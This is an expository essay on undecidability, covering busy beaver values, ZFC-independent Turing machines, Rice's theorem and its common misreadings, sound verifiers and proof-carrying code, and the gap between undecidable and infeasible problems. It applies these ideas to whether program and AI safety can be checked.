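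If "safe" means never issuing a certain forbidden command, then "this program is safe" has the same form as "*M* never halts". An unsafe program has a finite run that proves it unsafe. So a critic who shows that ZFC can neither prove nor refute the safety of some program has shown that the program is safe, even if the critic meant the result as a reason for pessimism about it.

### The busy beaver and the five-state machines

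The busy beaver function turns the halting problem into a list of separate questions, some of which people have answered. It concerns Turing machines, which read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a table with one row for each of their states. With *n* states and two symbols, only finitely many tables are possible. S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before halting, starting from a blank tape. Tibor Radó introduced the function in 1962 as a simple example of one that no algorithm can compute. If one could, we could decide whether any of these *n*-state machines halts from a blank tape by running it for S(*n*) steps and checking whether it had stopped.

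Each value is nevertheless a definite number. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963, Radó called the situation for four states "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of the fourth value twenty years later. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but other machines might have run longer before halting. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove S(5) = 47,176,870.

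Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that none does. They reduced the 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines to 181,385,789 that had to be classified. To do this, they filled in the entries of each machine's table only when its run needed them, so that machines differing only in unused or relabelled entries did not count separately.

They classified almost all of them with "deciders", algorithms that each handle one large family of machines. Most deciders look for a set of configurations, where a configuration is the complete condition of the machine and its tape at one moment. The set must include the starting configuration and no halting one, and no step of the machine may lead out of it. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. Turing's count of black counters worked similarly, by finding something that no permitted move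 could change for the worse.

The deciders left thirteen machines unsettled, so the collaborators wrote a separate proof for each. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many for any computer to simulate one at a time. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. The proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks every step of a formal proof, verified the whole argument, including that the list of machines was complete.

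Anyone can now decide whether a five-state machine started on a blank tape halts by running it for 47,176,870 steps. If it is still running after that, it will never stop. A finite table of the answers always existed, as it does for any finite set of machines, and the collaboration worked out its contents. Radó and Brady knew the subject as well as anyone, and each was too pessimistic about the next value, though neither had made a mathematical error. The undecidability of halting did not imply that S(4) or S(5) could not be determined.

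The method does not carry over automatically to larger machines. No universal decider can exist, so extending the method takes skill in inventing deciders for new families of machines.

### Six states

A six-state machine can run for much longer before it halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound for S(6) of 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, from a machine that a contributor called mxdys discovered in June 2025. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below it. A second tower contains 10↑↑8 tens, and the full expression is a third tower, with as many tens as the value of the second. Nobody could run this machine to the end, but the contributors know that it halts because they found rules that describe enormous numbers of its steps at once.

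According to BusyBeaverWiki, 608 six-state machines remained undecided on October 30, 2026, counting two machines as one if solving either would solve the other. A year earlier, the list had 1,618. The site's newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), attributes much of September's increase in solved machines to AI solvers.

At least one of the remaining machines, Antihydra, looks very hard. Contributors discovered it in June 2024. Its behaviour depends on the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, and so on, where each number is one and a half times the previous one, rounded down. Antihydra halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This would be extremely unlikely if odd and even numbers turned up as in coin tosses, so people expect the machine to run forever, but nobody has proved it. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem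 about repeatedly halving a number or tripling it and adding one.

Calling Antihydra undecidable would be wrong in either sense of the word. A single machine is not a decision problem, and nobody has shown that Antihydra's behaviour is independent of ZFC or even of Peano arithmetic. A proof of independence would show that Antihydra never halts, which would remove it from the list.

### How small a machine can escape ZFC

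Z is easy to describe in words, but a Turing machine that checks set-theoretic proofs needs many states. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit one that anyone had tried to keep small, with 7,910 states. It relied on a combinatorial statement of Harvey Friedman's instead of searching directly for a contradiction in ZFC, and Friedman has not published a proof that the statement has the required properties. Aaronson, in *Three announcements*, describes how Stefan O'Rear replaced this approach with a program that looks for contradictions in a system equivalent to ZFC. O'Rear had a machine with 748 states before the end of the same month.

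The record has since fallen to 215 states. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 432-state machine from August 2025, then machines with 335, 254, 230 and 215 states, all four found within eleven days in October 2026. The discoverers of the 254- and 230-state machines used ChatGPT. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine on October 21. Rocq has checked the three smallest machines.

A machine like this also limits what ZFC can prove about the busy beaver function. Suppose ZFC could prove the correct value of S(215). It could then prove that the 215-state machine is still running after that many steps, and therefore never halts. But the machine halts if and only if ZFC contains a contradiction, so ZFC would have proved its own consistency, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent.

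For every theory that is sound about arithmetic, there is a number of states at and beyond which it cannot prove the value of S. For ZFC this number is between 6 and 215; it is at least 6 because the proof for five states can be carried out in ZFC. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC cannot prove the value for 20 states, and that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it for 10. In a comment on his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he wrote that he should lower his guesses about where independence starts.

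If ZFC can't prove the value of S(*n*), that only means it can't settle the halting question for at least one *n*-state machine, so none of these numbers is a threshold for single machines. ZFC easily proves that many machines with thousands of states halt or don't halt, and no one knows whether there is a machine with fewer than 215 states that it can't settle.

### The Riemann hypothesis was a halting question

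Many famous conjectures correspond to particular machines. Blanchard and colleagues report that knowing whether one 25-state machine ever halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, because the machine stops if it finds a counterexample.

The Riemann hypothesis looks less suitable. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. But it has equivalent forms that a machine can test one number at a time. Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that the hypothesis is true exactly when every whole number *n* from 1 upwards satisfies

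σ(*n*) ≤ *H*ₙ + e^(*H*ₙ) · ln *H*ₙ

where σ(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n*, and *H*ₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.3, so the inequality only just holds. A program can work through more and more values of *n*, computing the right side to more and more decimal places, and stop if it ever finds that the left side is definitely larger. This program halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

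Yuri Matiyasevich, O'Rear and Aaronson constructed a Turing machine with the same property and only 744 states. In September 2026, Joseph Shunia published a preprint with a 120-state version, according to BusyBeaverWiki. Until then, computers had found no violation and nobody knew whether the Riemann machine would ever stop, which is still the case for the Goldbach machine.

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge (2026) announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, another proof assistant. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers certified that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid according to several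 independently written checkers. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided set theory is reliable.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he ran his own checks on the University of Waterloo's computers and found no errors. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also checked a version of about 76,000 lines that appeared on November 25, and six checkers accepted it. A version that people can read comfortably will take longer. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, but its central inequality still rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses, and the guide takes some of its inputs from the Lean code.

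The proof settled a halting instance, since it implies that the 744-state Riemann machine never stops. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, the answer came from number theory and not from watching a machine run. ZFC cannot prove the value of S(744), because adding unused states to the 215-state machine gives a 744-state machine whose halting ZFC cannot decide. That does not put every 744-state machine beyond proof, as the Riemann machine shows.

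### Whether a question could defeat every method of proof

There could still be a true statement of the form "*M* never halts" that no acceptable method can prove. Logicians call a statement *absolutely undecidable* if no such method can prove either it or its negation. Without the word "acceptable", no true statement would qualify, because every true statement is an axiom of some sound theory. An acceptable method has to be something like proof from principles that a reasoner could come to have good grounds to believe, and nobody has made that notion precise.

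Gödel discussed the possibility in 1951, in his Gibbs Lecture to the American Mathematical Society. He concluded that at least one of two things must be true. Either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that it can never solve. (Any halting question translates into a question about whether such an equation has a solution.)

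The argument about *T* extends to human mathematicians. Suppose that all the statements of the form "*M* never halts" that they could ever prove, given unlimited time, are true. If some algorithm lists exactly these statements, it can replace the search through *T*'s proofs in that argument. The list must then omit a true statement of this form, which mathematicians could never prove and, since it is true, could never refute. If no algorithm lists them, human mathematics goes beyond what any single machine can produce.

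Gödel's argument doesn't establish which alternative holds, but he preferred the first. Sieg traces Gödel's claim that machines can never replace mathematicians to 1939, and describes a 1972 note in which Gödel looked for a process that people but not machines could use to find ever stronger axioms of infinity. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued for the first alternative outright. Sieg points out that Turing also accepted that going beyond a particular formal theory takes non-mechanical steps of intuition.

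Solomon Feferman examined Gödel's lecture critically in *Are There Absolutely Unsolvable Problems?* (2006). The question is whether everything true in mathematics, which Gödel called "objective" mathematics, coincides with everything people can prove, which he called "subjective" mathematics. Feferman later suggested a position between Gödel's two alternatives. Mathematicians might be bound by a finite set of open-ended principles that apply to new concepts as people introduce them. Mathematical reasoning would then follow rules without being any one fixed formal theory. This makes it less clear that "all the statements mathematicians could ever prove" is a definite collection, as Gödel's reasoning requires.

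Peter Koellner looked for examples of absolutely undecidable statements in *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability* (2006). His candidates came from set theory, the obvious one being the continuum hypothesis. He argued that there is a convincing case for new axioms that settle many questions ZFC leaves open, and reasonable prospects of settling the continuum hypothesis as well. He concluded that nobody had made a convincing case that any particular statement is absolutely undecidable. The continuum hypothesis is a harder case than any halting question, because no finite computation bears on it.

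Constructivists, including intuitionists such as Brouwer and Heyting, go further and deny that anyone could ever show that a particular statement can be neither proved nor refuted. For them, being true means having a proof, and showing that a statement can never have a proof refutes it. Showing that a statement can be neither proved nor refuted would therefore refute it while also showing that it has no refutation, which is a contradiction. They do not infer from this that mathematicians will settle every question.

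Most mathematicians don't share this view of truth, but for halting questions they can reach the same conclusion without it. Suppose someone proved, by acceptable methods, that no acceptable method could ever establish either that *M* halts or that *M* never halts. If *M* halted, the record of its run would establish that it does. So *M* never halts, and the supposed proof has just established this, contrary to what it was meant to show. There can be no such proof for any machine. (The argument allows proofs of any length, so it does not exclude showing that every proof is too long for anyone to write down.)

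Nobody has proved whether absolutely undecidable halting questions exist. If any do, no one can ever prove that a particular machine's halting question is one of them. The same is true of questions about a program's safety, when "safe" means never issuing a forbidden command. Someone who says that nobody could ever establish whether a particular program is safe may conceivably be right, but could never prove it.

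## Checking an appeal to Rice's theorem

People who argue that nobody can verify a program, or guarantee that an AI system is aligned, often cite Rice's theorem instead of the halting theorem because it covers far more questions about what programs do. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the theorem for sets of whole numbers, each given by a program that lists its members. Textbooks now usually state it for the functions that programs compute. In that version, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property.

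A property is semantic if it depends only on the function a program computes, so two programs that halt on the same inputs with the same results either both have it or both lack it. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. "Returns 0 on input 0" and "halts on every input" meet both conditions. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not semantic, because a program can lose this property when blank lines are added, even though it still computes the same function.

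### A program that waits before it acts

Suppose some algorithm D decides a semantic, non-trivial property P. Let LOOP be a program that runs forever on every input, and assume for now that LOOP lacks P. Since P is non-trivial, some program G has it. Given any program M and input *w*, we can write:

```
program R(x):
    run M on w and discard its output
    run G on x and return the result
```

If M halts on *w*, then R computes the same function as G, so R has P. If M runs forever on *w*, then R never returns, so it computes the same function as LOOP and lacks P. Running D on R would therefore show whether M halts on *w*. This works for every M and *w*, so D would give us a decision procedure for halting, but no such procedure exists.

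If LOOP has P, we can use the opposite property, "lacks P", which D also decides once we swap its answers. This step is easy to forget, and Brown University's *Topics in Programming Languages*, a set of lecture slides from 2025, omits it from the same construction. The proof fails without it if, for example, P is "never returns 7" and G always returns 1. R then never returns 7 whether or not M halts, so we can't use D's answer about R to determine whether M halts. The proof works if we use the opposite property, "returns 7 on some input", and a G that returns 7.

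Another proof doesn't need to determine whether LOOP has P. Let G be a program that has P and N a program that lacks it. We can write a program that runs D on its own text, then behaves like N if D answers "yes" and like G if D answers "no", so D is wrong about this program. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026), which formalises the theorem for a proof assistant, also never determines whether LOOP has the property.

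Rice's theorem does not cover the notion of safety used so far. A program that issues a forbidden command and then returns 5 computes the same function as one that only returns 5, so "never issues the forbidden command" is not a property of the function. This kind of safety is still undecidable, as the earlier reduction from halting shows. Pérez-Acle also proves a version of Rice's theorem for any requirement that depends only on a program's observable behaviour, including commands and published messages as well as results. Someone who applies the theorem to a looser idea of safety, such as one that depends on who uses the system, first has to restate that idea as a property of the program's behaviour.

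### One given program

We can establish non-trivial semantic properties of some programs, although some people take Rice's theorem to mean that nobody can establish any property of any given program. For example, if a program's only instruction is to return 0, anyone can see from its text that it halts on every input and returns 0 on input 0. Both properties are semantic and non-trivial.

Rice guarded against this reading. He stated that no effective general method yields any information about a set from the program that lists it, but added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The first remark is too strong unless "information" means a yes-or-no answer in every case, because earlier in the paper Rice gives a general procedure that confirms that a given number *k* is on a program's list whenever it is there.

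Fox (2024) draws the same distinction in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, pointing out that computer scientists have worked out the complexity class of many particular problems, even though no algorithm could do so for every program.

The word "trivial" can also mislead. In the theorem, a trivial property is one that all programs have or that none has. *Rice's theorem*, a page of university course notes, describes telling what a program does from its source code as "either trivial or impossible", which a reader could take to mean that every question about a program is either easy or hopeless. Whether a given program has a non-trivial property may be easy to work out, or it may take three centuries, as it did for the machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

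### Text and running time

A University of Illinois course page describes the theorem as showing that we can't make programs that answer "any non-trivial question about other programs". This leaves out the word "semantic". "Does this program halt within 1,000 steps on input 0?" is a non-trivial question, but it is decidable, like the earlier question with a ten-step limit. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because adding 1,000 steps of idle work to a program can change the answer without changing the function it computes. The page later notes that undecidability only rules out solving every instance, but an algorithm does solve every instance of this question.

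An algorithm can even decide whether a Turing machine halts within 1,000 steps on *every* input. In that time the machine can read at most the first 1,000 symbols of its input, so the algorithm has only finitely many cases to check.

A property that Rice's theorem doesn't cover may still be undecidable. One example is whether a program's running time stays below some fixed multiple of *n*² on all inputs of length *n*. Given any machine M, we can write a program that simulates M for *n* steps, then stops if M is still running and idles for *n*³ steps if M has halted. The program stays within the limit exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that answered the running-time question for every program would therefore decide the halting problem.

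Fox tries to make the same point with machines that have exactly *n* states and halt on every input. His proof assumes that if each *n* has a decision procedure, then a single procedure works for every *n*, which reverses the order of the quantifiers. If the machines all use the same symbols, only finitely many of them have *n* states, so for each *n* a finite table decides the question.

So dismissing an appeal to Rice's theorem on these grounds takes two steps. The first is to show that the property depends on a program's text or speed, which means the theorem doesn't prove it undecidable. The second is to show that the property is decidable, which requires an algorithm.

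### Finding out without running the program

It is also common to infer from the theorem that the only way to find out what a program does is to run it. Consider this loop:

```
x = 1
while x ≠ 0:
    x = x + 2
```

The variable *x* starts as an odd number, and adding 2 to an odd number gives another odd number. Zero is even, so *x* never equals 0 and the loop never ends. The argument still works on a computer that stores *x* in 32 bits and wraps round after the largest value, because wrapping round subtracts 2³², which is even. If *x* can grow without limit, running the loop cannot show that it never ends, however long it runs.

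Reginald Raye's essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence* (August 2026) applies Rice's theorem to superintelligence. Raye states the theorem correctly, then writes that in general you "cannot determine what an arbitrary program will do without running it". He concludes that a superintelligence reasoning about another one, or about itself, is "therefore reduced to simulation", which takes at least as much computation as running the simulated system. He argues that, as a result, intelligences cannot in general be transparent to each other.

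Rice's theorem rules out every general method of deciding a nontrivial semantic property of programs, including methods that run the program. When running a particular program doesn't settle the question, as with the loop above, an argument about the program's text may still settle it.

Raye also uses "therefore" to move from arbitrary programs to one particular kind, superintelligent systems. To justify that step, he would need to show that no shorter argument exists about such a system, and he doesn't. If we keep his words "arbitrary" and "in general", his conclusion is only that no system can work out every semantic property of every program. Two systems could still understand a great deal about each other, especially if their designers had made them easy to analyse.

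The claim about computing time doesn't follow either. The parity argument takes a few lines and covers infinitely many steps. The proof that Skelet #1 never halts also covers far more steps than any computer could run one at a time. Other theorems show that predicting some programs takes about as long as running them, but they concern computing time, not undecidability.

### Machines and languages outside the theorem

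Rice's theorem assumes a programming language that can express every computable function. Finite-state machines can't do this. A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time, has a fixed number of states and no other memory, and accepts or rejects the input when it reaches the end.

Whether a finite-state machine accepts any input is a non-trivial semantic question, yet it is decidable. If the machine has *k* states, we only need to test the inputs with fewer than *k* symbols. If the machine accepts a longer input, it must be in the same state twice while reading it, and we can delete the symbols it reads between those two moments without changing the result. Repeating this eventually leaves an accepted input with fewer than *k* symbols. An algorithm can also decide whether two finite-state machines accept the same inputs.

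Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 three-state systems of a simple kind and found that 1,850 never perform the forbidden operation and 894 do. Real computers also have finite memory, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to the programs that a particular computer can hold, although an exact check may take far too long to be useful.

Programming languages can fall outside the theorem too. The Brown slides state that it is "only true for Turing-complete languages", meaning languages that can express every computable function. They give the example of Dhall, a configuration language without general recursion, and note that such a language has no halting problem. That is correct, because every program in it halts. But other questions about its programs may still be undecidable. For any machine M, consider this program:

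```
program T(n):
    run M for n steps
    if M has halted then return 1
    else return 0
```

T halts on every input, and it returns 0 on every input exactly when M never halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every program of this kind, whether it always returns 0. A language can express T even if it only allows loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start.

In 1953, Rice proved that his theorem still holds for programs that always halt. He remarked that restricting them further to primitive recursive functions, the ones that loops of this limited kind can compute, does not help. His version classifies a program by the set of all the values it lists, so it covers questions such as whether T ever returns 1. It does not cover whether T returns 0 on input 5, which we can answer by running T once. Guaranteeing that every program halts therefore makes questions about a single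 input decidable, but many questions about all inputs remain undecidable.

### Verifiers that may abstain

A static analyzer checks a program's text for errors without running it, and many programmers use one every day. The same course notes, *Rice's theorem*, also state that "making a static analyzer is impossible", but they immediately explain that the theorem concerns perfect analyzers and that real ones are imperfect.

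Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018), in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, define a verifier as an algorithm that takes a program and an assertion about it, always stops, and answers either "true" or "don't know". A verifier is sound if it never answers "true" when the assertion is false, and a sound verifier is precise if it answers "true" whenever the assertion is true. They prove a form of Rice's theorem for verifiers, that no sound verifier is precise for semantic, non-trivial assertions. The theorem still allows sound verifiers that answer "don't know" about some true assertions.

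Many such verifiers keep an approximate record of what a program could do. For example, a verifier might record only each variable's range. Suppose *x* is between 0 and 10, and a program issues a forbidden command if *x* − *x* is not 0. The program is safe, but the verifier calculates that one number between 0 and 10 minus another lies between −10 and 10. It cannot rule out a value other than 0, so it returns "don't know". A better verifier could add a rule for subtracting a variable from itself, but it would still fail on some other safe program.

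Pérez-Acle lists the eBPF verifier among the mechanisms already in use. It checks small programs that people want to load into the core of an operating system, admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest. He also tested a very crude rule that approves one of his finite systems only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, even in a part that never runs. The rule approved no unsafe systems, but it approved 71.9% of the safe systems with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Undecidability did not cause the rule to reject safe systems, since every system could be checked exactly.

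Another approach is to ask whoever supplies a program to supply a proof as well. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea, known as proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. For the loop that adds 2 to *x*, the supplier could attach the note "*x* is odd whenever the loop's condition is tested". A checker then has to confirm that *x* is odd at the start, that one pass through the loop keeps it odd, and that an odd number is never 0. The checker always stops, and it doesn't have to come up with the idea of parity, because the supplier has already done the difficult work of finding a proof. The user only has to trust the checker.

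The person who decides which programs may run doesn't have to admit every safe one. Pérez-Acle shows that they need only a checkable set that contains every program they must admit and none they must refuse. Such a set may be easy to define if they can require suppliers to write programs in a particular form or attach proofs. No such set exists if they must admit every safe program exactly as its author wrote it.

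### Which properties can be confirmed

Rice's theorem covers all non-trivial semantic properties, including some that are semi-decidable. For instance, if a program returns 0 on input 0, a procedure can confirm this by running the program on that input. Rice showed how to construct many semi-decidable properties and conjectured that his method produces all of them. Later logicians proved the conjecture, now called the Rice–Shapiro theorem.

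According to the theorem, a semantic property is semi-decidable exactly when an algorithm can list finite tables of inputs and results such that a program has the property if and only if it matches every entry in at least one table. The property "returns 0 on input 0" needs only one table with one entry. Given such a list, we can confirm that a program has the property by running it on the inputs in every table, a few steps at a time, until one table matches.

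The converse takes two constructions, both of which use the fact that no procedure confirms every non-halting instance.

*A program cannot lose a semi-decidable property by returning results on more inputs.* Suppose program F has the property, and program E lacks it but returns everything F returns and more. For any program M and input *w*, we can write a program that, on input *x*, runs F on *x* and M on *w* side by side. If F finishes first, the program returns F's result, and if M halts first, it runs E on *x*. This program computes F's function if M never halts and E's function if M halts. A procedure that confirmed the property would therefore confirm exactly the cases in which M never halts, which no procedure can do.

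*Finitely many results must be enough.* Suppose F has the property, but no program that returns only finitely many of F's results has it. Write a program that, on input *x*, runs M on *w* for *x* steps, then behaves like F if M is still running and loops forever if M has halted. If M never halts, this program computes F's function. If M halts, the program returns only finitely many of F's results and so lacks the property. Again, confirming that this program has the property would confirm that M never halts.

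These two facts mean that a program has a semi-decidable property exactly when some finite part of its behaviour has it. We can then list the finite tables that have the property by writing a program for each table and using the confirming procedure to test that program.

If a semantic property is decidable, then both the property and its opposite are semi-decidable. LOOP, which returns nothing, has one of the two. Every program returns at least as much as LOOP, so every program has that one as well. The property is therefore trivial, as Rice's theorem states.

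The theorem sorts familiar properties as follows:

| Property | Can a procedure confirm every program that has it? | Can a procedure confirm every program that lacks it? |
|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 on input 0 | Yes | No |
| Never returns 7 on any input | No | Yes |
| Halts on every input | No | No |

Pérez-Acle proves a similar theorem for visible behaviour and draws practical advice from it. A finite record can show that a program has met a requirement to publish a signed statement before it acts, but not a requirement never to do something or to answer every request eventually. Someone who needs to be able to confirm every acceptable program should therefore ask for something the program visibly does.

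### Finding a true assertion and checking one

Cousot and colleagues compare verifiers with analysers. A verifier checks a given assertion about a program, whereas an analyser takes only the program and has to produce a true assertion about it. For the loop above, an analyser might return "*x* is always odd".

Any analyser can serve as a verifier. To check an assertion, we run the analyser and see whether the assertion it returns implies the one we were given. An algorithm can do this because the definition requires implication between assertions to be decidable. A verifier can also serve as an analyser if there are only finitely many possible assertions and the verifier meets some mild conditions, such as being able to prove "*a* and *b*" whenever it can prove *a* and *b* separately. We then try every assertion and return the strongest one that the verifier proves.

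With infinitely many assertions, this can fail. Cousot and colleagues take the assertions "halts on input 0 within *n* steps", for every *n*, and one assertion that is true of every program. A verifier can check each of these by running the program for *n* steps. An equally powerful analyser would have to return the exact number of steps if the program halts, and the assertion that is true of every program if it doesn't. It would then decide whether any given program halts on input 0, which is impossible.

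They also claim that no algorithm can convert verifiers into equally powerful analysers for *any* infinite set of assertions, but their proof establishes this only for sets like the one in the example. The general claim is false, because if the set consists of infinitely many differently worded assertions that are true of every program, an analyser can return the first one. The example does prove that checking can be possible when finding is not. So a proof that no algorithm can find the strongest true guarantee for every program does not show that no algorithm can check a guarantee that a developer proposes.

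### The programs a sound verifier turns away

Rice's theorem implies that if a sound verifier for a non-trivial semantic property always stops, it rejects infinitely many programs that have the property. The table argument that Pérez-Acle used for safe programs proves this for every such property.

How much it matters that a verifier rejects some safe programs depends partly on whether people can rewrite those programs. For example, a verifier might approve a program only if it consists of a fixed interpreter followed by some other program *p*. The interpreter runs *p* but stops it just before any forbidden command. This verifier rejects almost every safe program as originally written, but a programmer can put the interpreter in front of any safe program and resubmit it. The verifier will approve the new version, which does exactly what the old one did, only more slowly.

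Nothing similar is possible for the property of halting on every input. Suppose a sound verifier approves infinitely many programs as always halting, and list them as *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on. Another program can take an input *n*, find *p*ₙ, run it on *n*, and return the result plus 1. This program always halts, but its output differs from that of each *p*ₙ on input *n*, so it computes a function that no approved program computes. The verifier will therefore reject every program that computes this function.

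## Telling undecidable from infeasible

An undecidability theorem rules out any decision procedure for a problem, even one with unlimited time and memory. A decidable problem may still be infeasible, meaning that an algorithm could solve it in principle but only with more time or memory than could be available. Raye confused undecidability with infeasibility when he inferred a minimum computing time from Rice's theorem, which is not about time.

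Max Newman, who had taught Turing at Cambridge, raised the question of time with him in a BBC radio discussion in 1952. Newman said that solving a problem doesn't mean finding a way to do it "between now and eternity". Turing replied that the time factor would involve "all the real technical difficulty". The exchange appears in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay on program verification.

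### A bad method and a good one

Turing's 1954 article on puzzles, which Copeland (2004) reprinted in *The Essential Turing*, begins with a sliding puzzle that can be solved by both kinds of method. Fifteen numbered squares sit in a four-by-four frame with one empty space, and the player slides neighbouring squares into the space. The question is whether the player can get from one given arrangement to another.

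One method is to list all 20,922,789,888,000 positions, work through the two, three or four moves each allows, and sort the positions into classes whose members can reach one another. The player can then look up whether the two arrangements are in the same class. Turing admitted that someone who had asked how to do the puzzle might find this answer "somehow rather insulting". It still fully answers the question of whether a systematic method exists, which he distinguished from whether there is a good one.

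The good method is to slide the empty space to its final place and then count how many swaps of two squares would put the rest in order. The player can solve the puzzle if this number is even but not if it is odd. Turing's example takes ten swaps, so it is possible, but swapping squares 14 and 15 afterwards would make it impossible.

To see why odd cases are impossible, colour the frame like a chessboard. Each slide interchanges the empty space with a neighbour and moves the space to the other colour. If the space ends where it began, the player has made an even number of slides, and so an even number of interchanges. An even number of interchanges never has the same effect as an odd number. (Proving that every even case is possible takes longer.)

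A computer that handled a billion positions a second would get through Turing's list in about six hours. It would need almost 500 million years for a five-by-five frame, while the parity rule would take only a few more interchanges.

### One question can belong to two classes

No problem is both undecidable and infeasible, because an infeasible problem has an algorithm. But people usually want the answer to one question, and the cost of settling it is independent of whether the class it comes from is decidable. All four combinations occur:

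| | Cheap to settle | Too costly by trying every case |
|---|---|---|
| **From a decidable problem** | Can these sliding squares reach the standard arrangement? | Does this neural network give a forbidden output on any of its 2^2,000 possible inputs? |
| **From an undecidable problem** | Does the loop that starts at 1 and keeps adding 2 ever reach 0? | Does this program halt, if it tries those 2^2,000 inputs, stops at a forbidden output and otherwise runs forever? |

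The two questions in the right-hand column always have the same answer. Treating the question about the network as a halting question moves it from a decidable class to an undecidable one but doesn't make it any harder.

### Finite systems with too many states

People sometimes respond to undecidability by pointing out that real computers have finite memory, which does make halting decidable. A machine with *m* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^*m* complete states. After 2^*m* steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state, from which it can only repeat itself, so we can decide whether it halts by running it for that many steps.

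In 1967 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky considered a machine with a million two-state parts, equivalent to 125 kilobytes of memory. It has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with 301,030 digits. Melo and colleagues use the same number as an example of a running time to avoid, and want AI systems that always stop within something like 2^80 steps. A computer taking 10^18 steps a second could do that many in two weeks.

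The number of states shows only that this method is too slow. Suppose the machine uses its million bits to store *x* in the loop that keeps adding 2. The loop passes through 2^999,999 odd numbers before it returns to 1, but the parity argument works just as well.

A feed-forward neural network passes its input once through a fixed series of layers, so it always does the same amount of computation. Melo and colleagues note that if the input is *L* bits long, someone could check the output on all 2^*L* inputs, which makes the problem decidable but intractable. For inputs of 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of plain text, there are about 10^602 possibilities. A computer that had checked 10^18 inputs a second since the Big Bang could by now have checked every 118-bit input. With one such computer for every atom in the observable universe, the limit would be 384 bits.

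Melo and colleagues also mention a less wasteful approach. Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions and compute a simple linear function on each, so a checker can go through the regions instead of the inputs. Some questions can be answered without checking the regions or running the network. For example, if the last layer replaces every number above 1 with 1, the output never exceeds 1 on any of the 10^602 inputs.

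For some decidable problems, mathematicians have proved that no method is fast on every instance. Presburger arithmetic consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, such as "for every *x* there is a *y* with *x* = *y* + *y* or *x* = *y* + *y* + 1", which says that every number is even or odd. Mojżesz Presburger found a decision procedure for it in 1929. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that every decision procedure takes at least 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps on some statement of length *n*, for some fixed *c* above 0 and all large enough *n*. If *c* were 0.1 and the bound already applied at 100 symbols, some statement of that length would take more than 10^308 steps. Other statements, including the example above, are easy to decide.

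### Bounded halting

Like the ten-step limit earlier, a limit of *T* steps makes a question about programs decidable, because a checker can run the program for *T* steps. That is practical when *T* is a million but not when it is 2^1,000,000, so it matters whether a checker could get the answer sooner by studying the program's text.

A version of the diagonal argument shows that no checker can do this for every program. Suppose C always determines correctly whether a program issues a forbidden command within *T* steps, and consider this program:

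```
program d:
    run C on the text of d and the limit T
    if C answers "safe" then
        issue the forbidden command
    else
        stop
```

If C answers early enough for d to act within *T* steps, the answer is wrong, because d issues the command if the answer is "safe" and stops without issuing it if the answer is "unsafe". Since C is never wrong, it must take so long that d reaches the limit while still waiting. d has then issued no command within *T* steps, so C can correctly answer "safe".

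Pérez-Acle turns this into what he calls a budget theorem. Let *t* be the number of steps that C spends on d. On machines that can simulate each other efficiently,

*c* · (*t* + *ℓ*) ≥ *T* − *c*₀

where *c* and *c*₀ are constants and *ℓ* is the length of C's input. The constant *c* depends on C, and mostly reflects how many steps d needs to simulate one step of C. Since d has to contain the number *T* but can write it in digits, *ℓ* grows only as fast as the logarithm of *T*. A very short program can therefore force a very long check.

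Pérez-Acle describes the time a checker needs as "essentially the whole limit", which is a little too strong. If d needs ten steps to simulate each step of C, the inequality guarantees only that C takes at least about *T*/10 steps. That still rules out any always-correct checker whose running time grows only as a power of the program's length and the number of digits in *T*.

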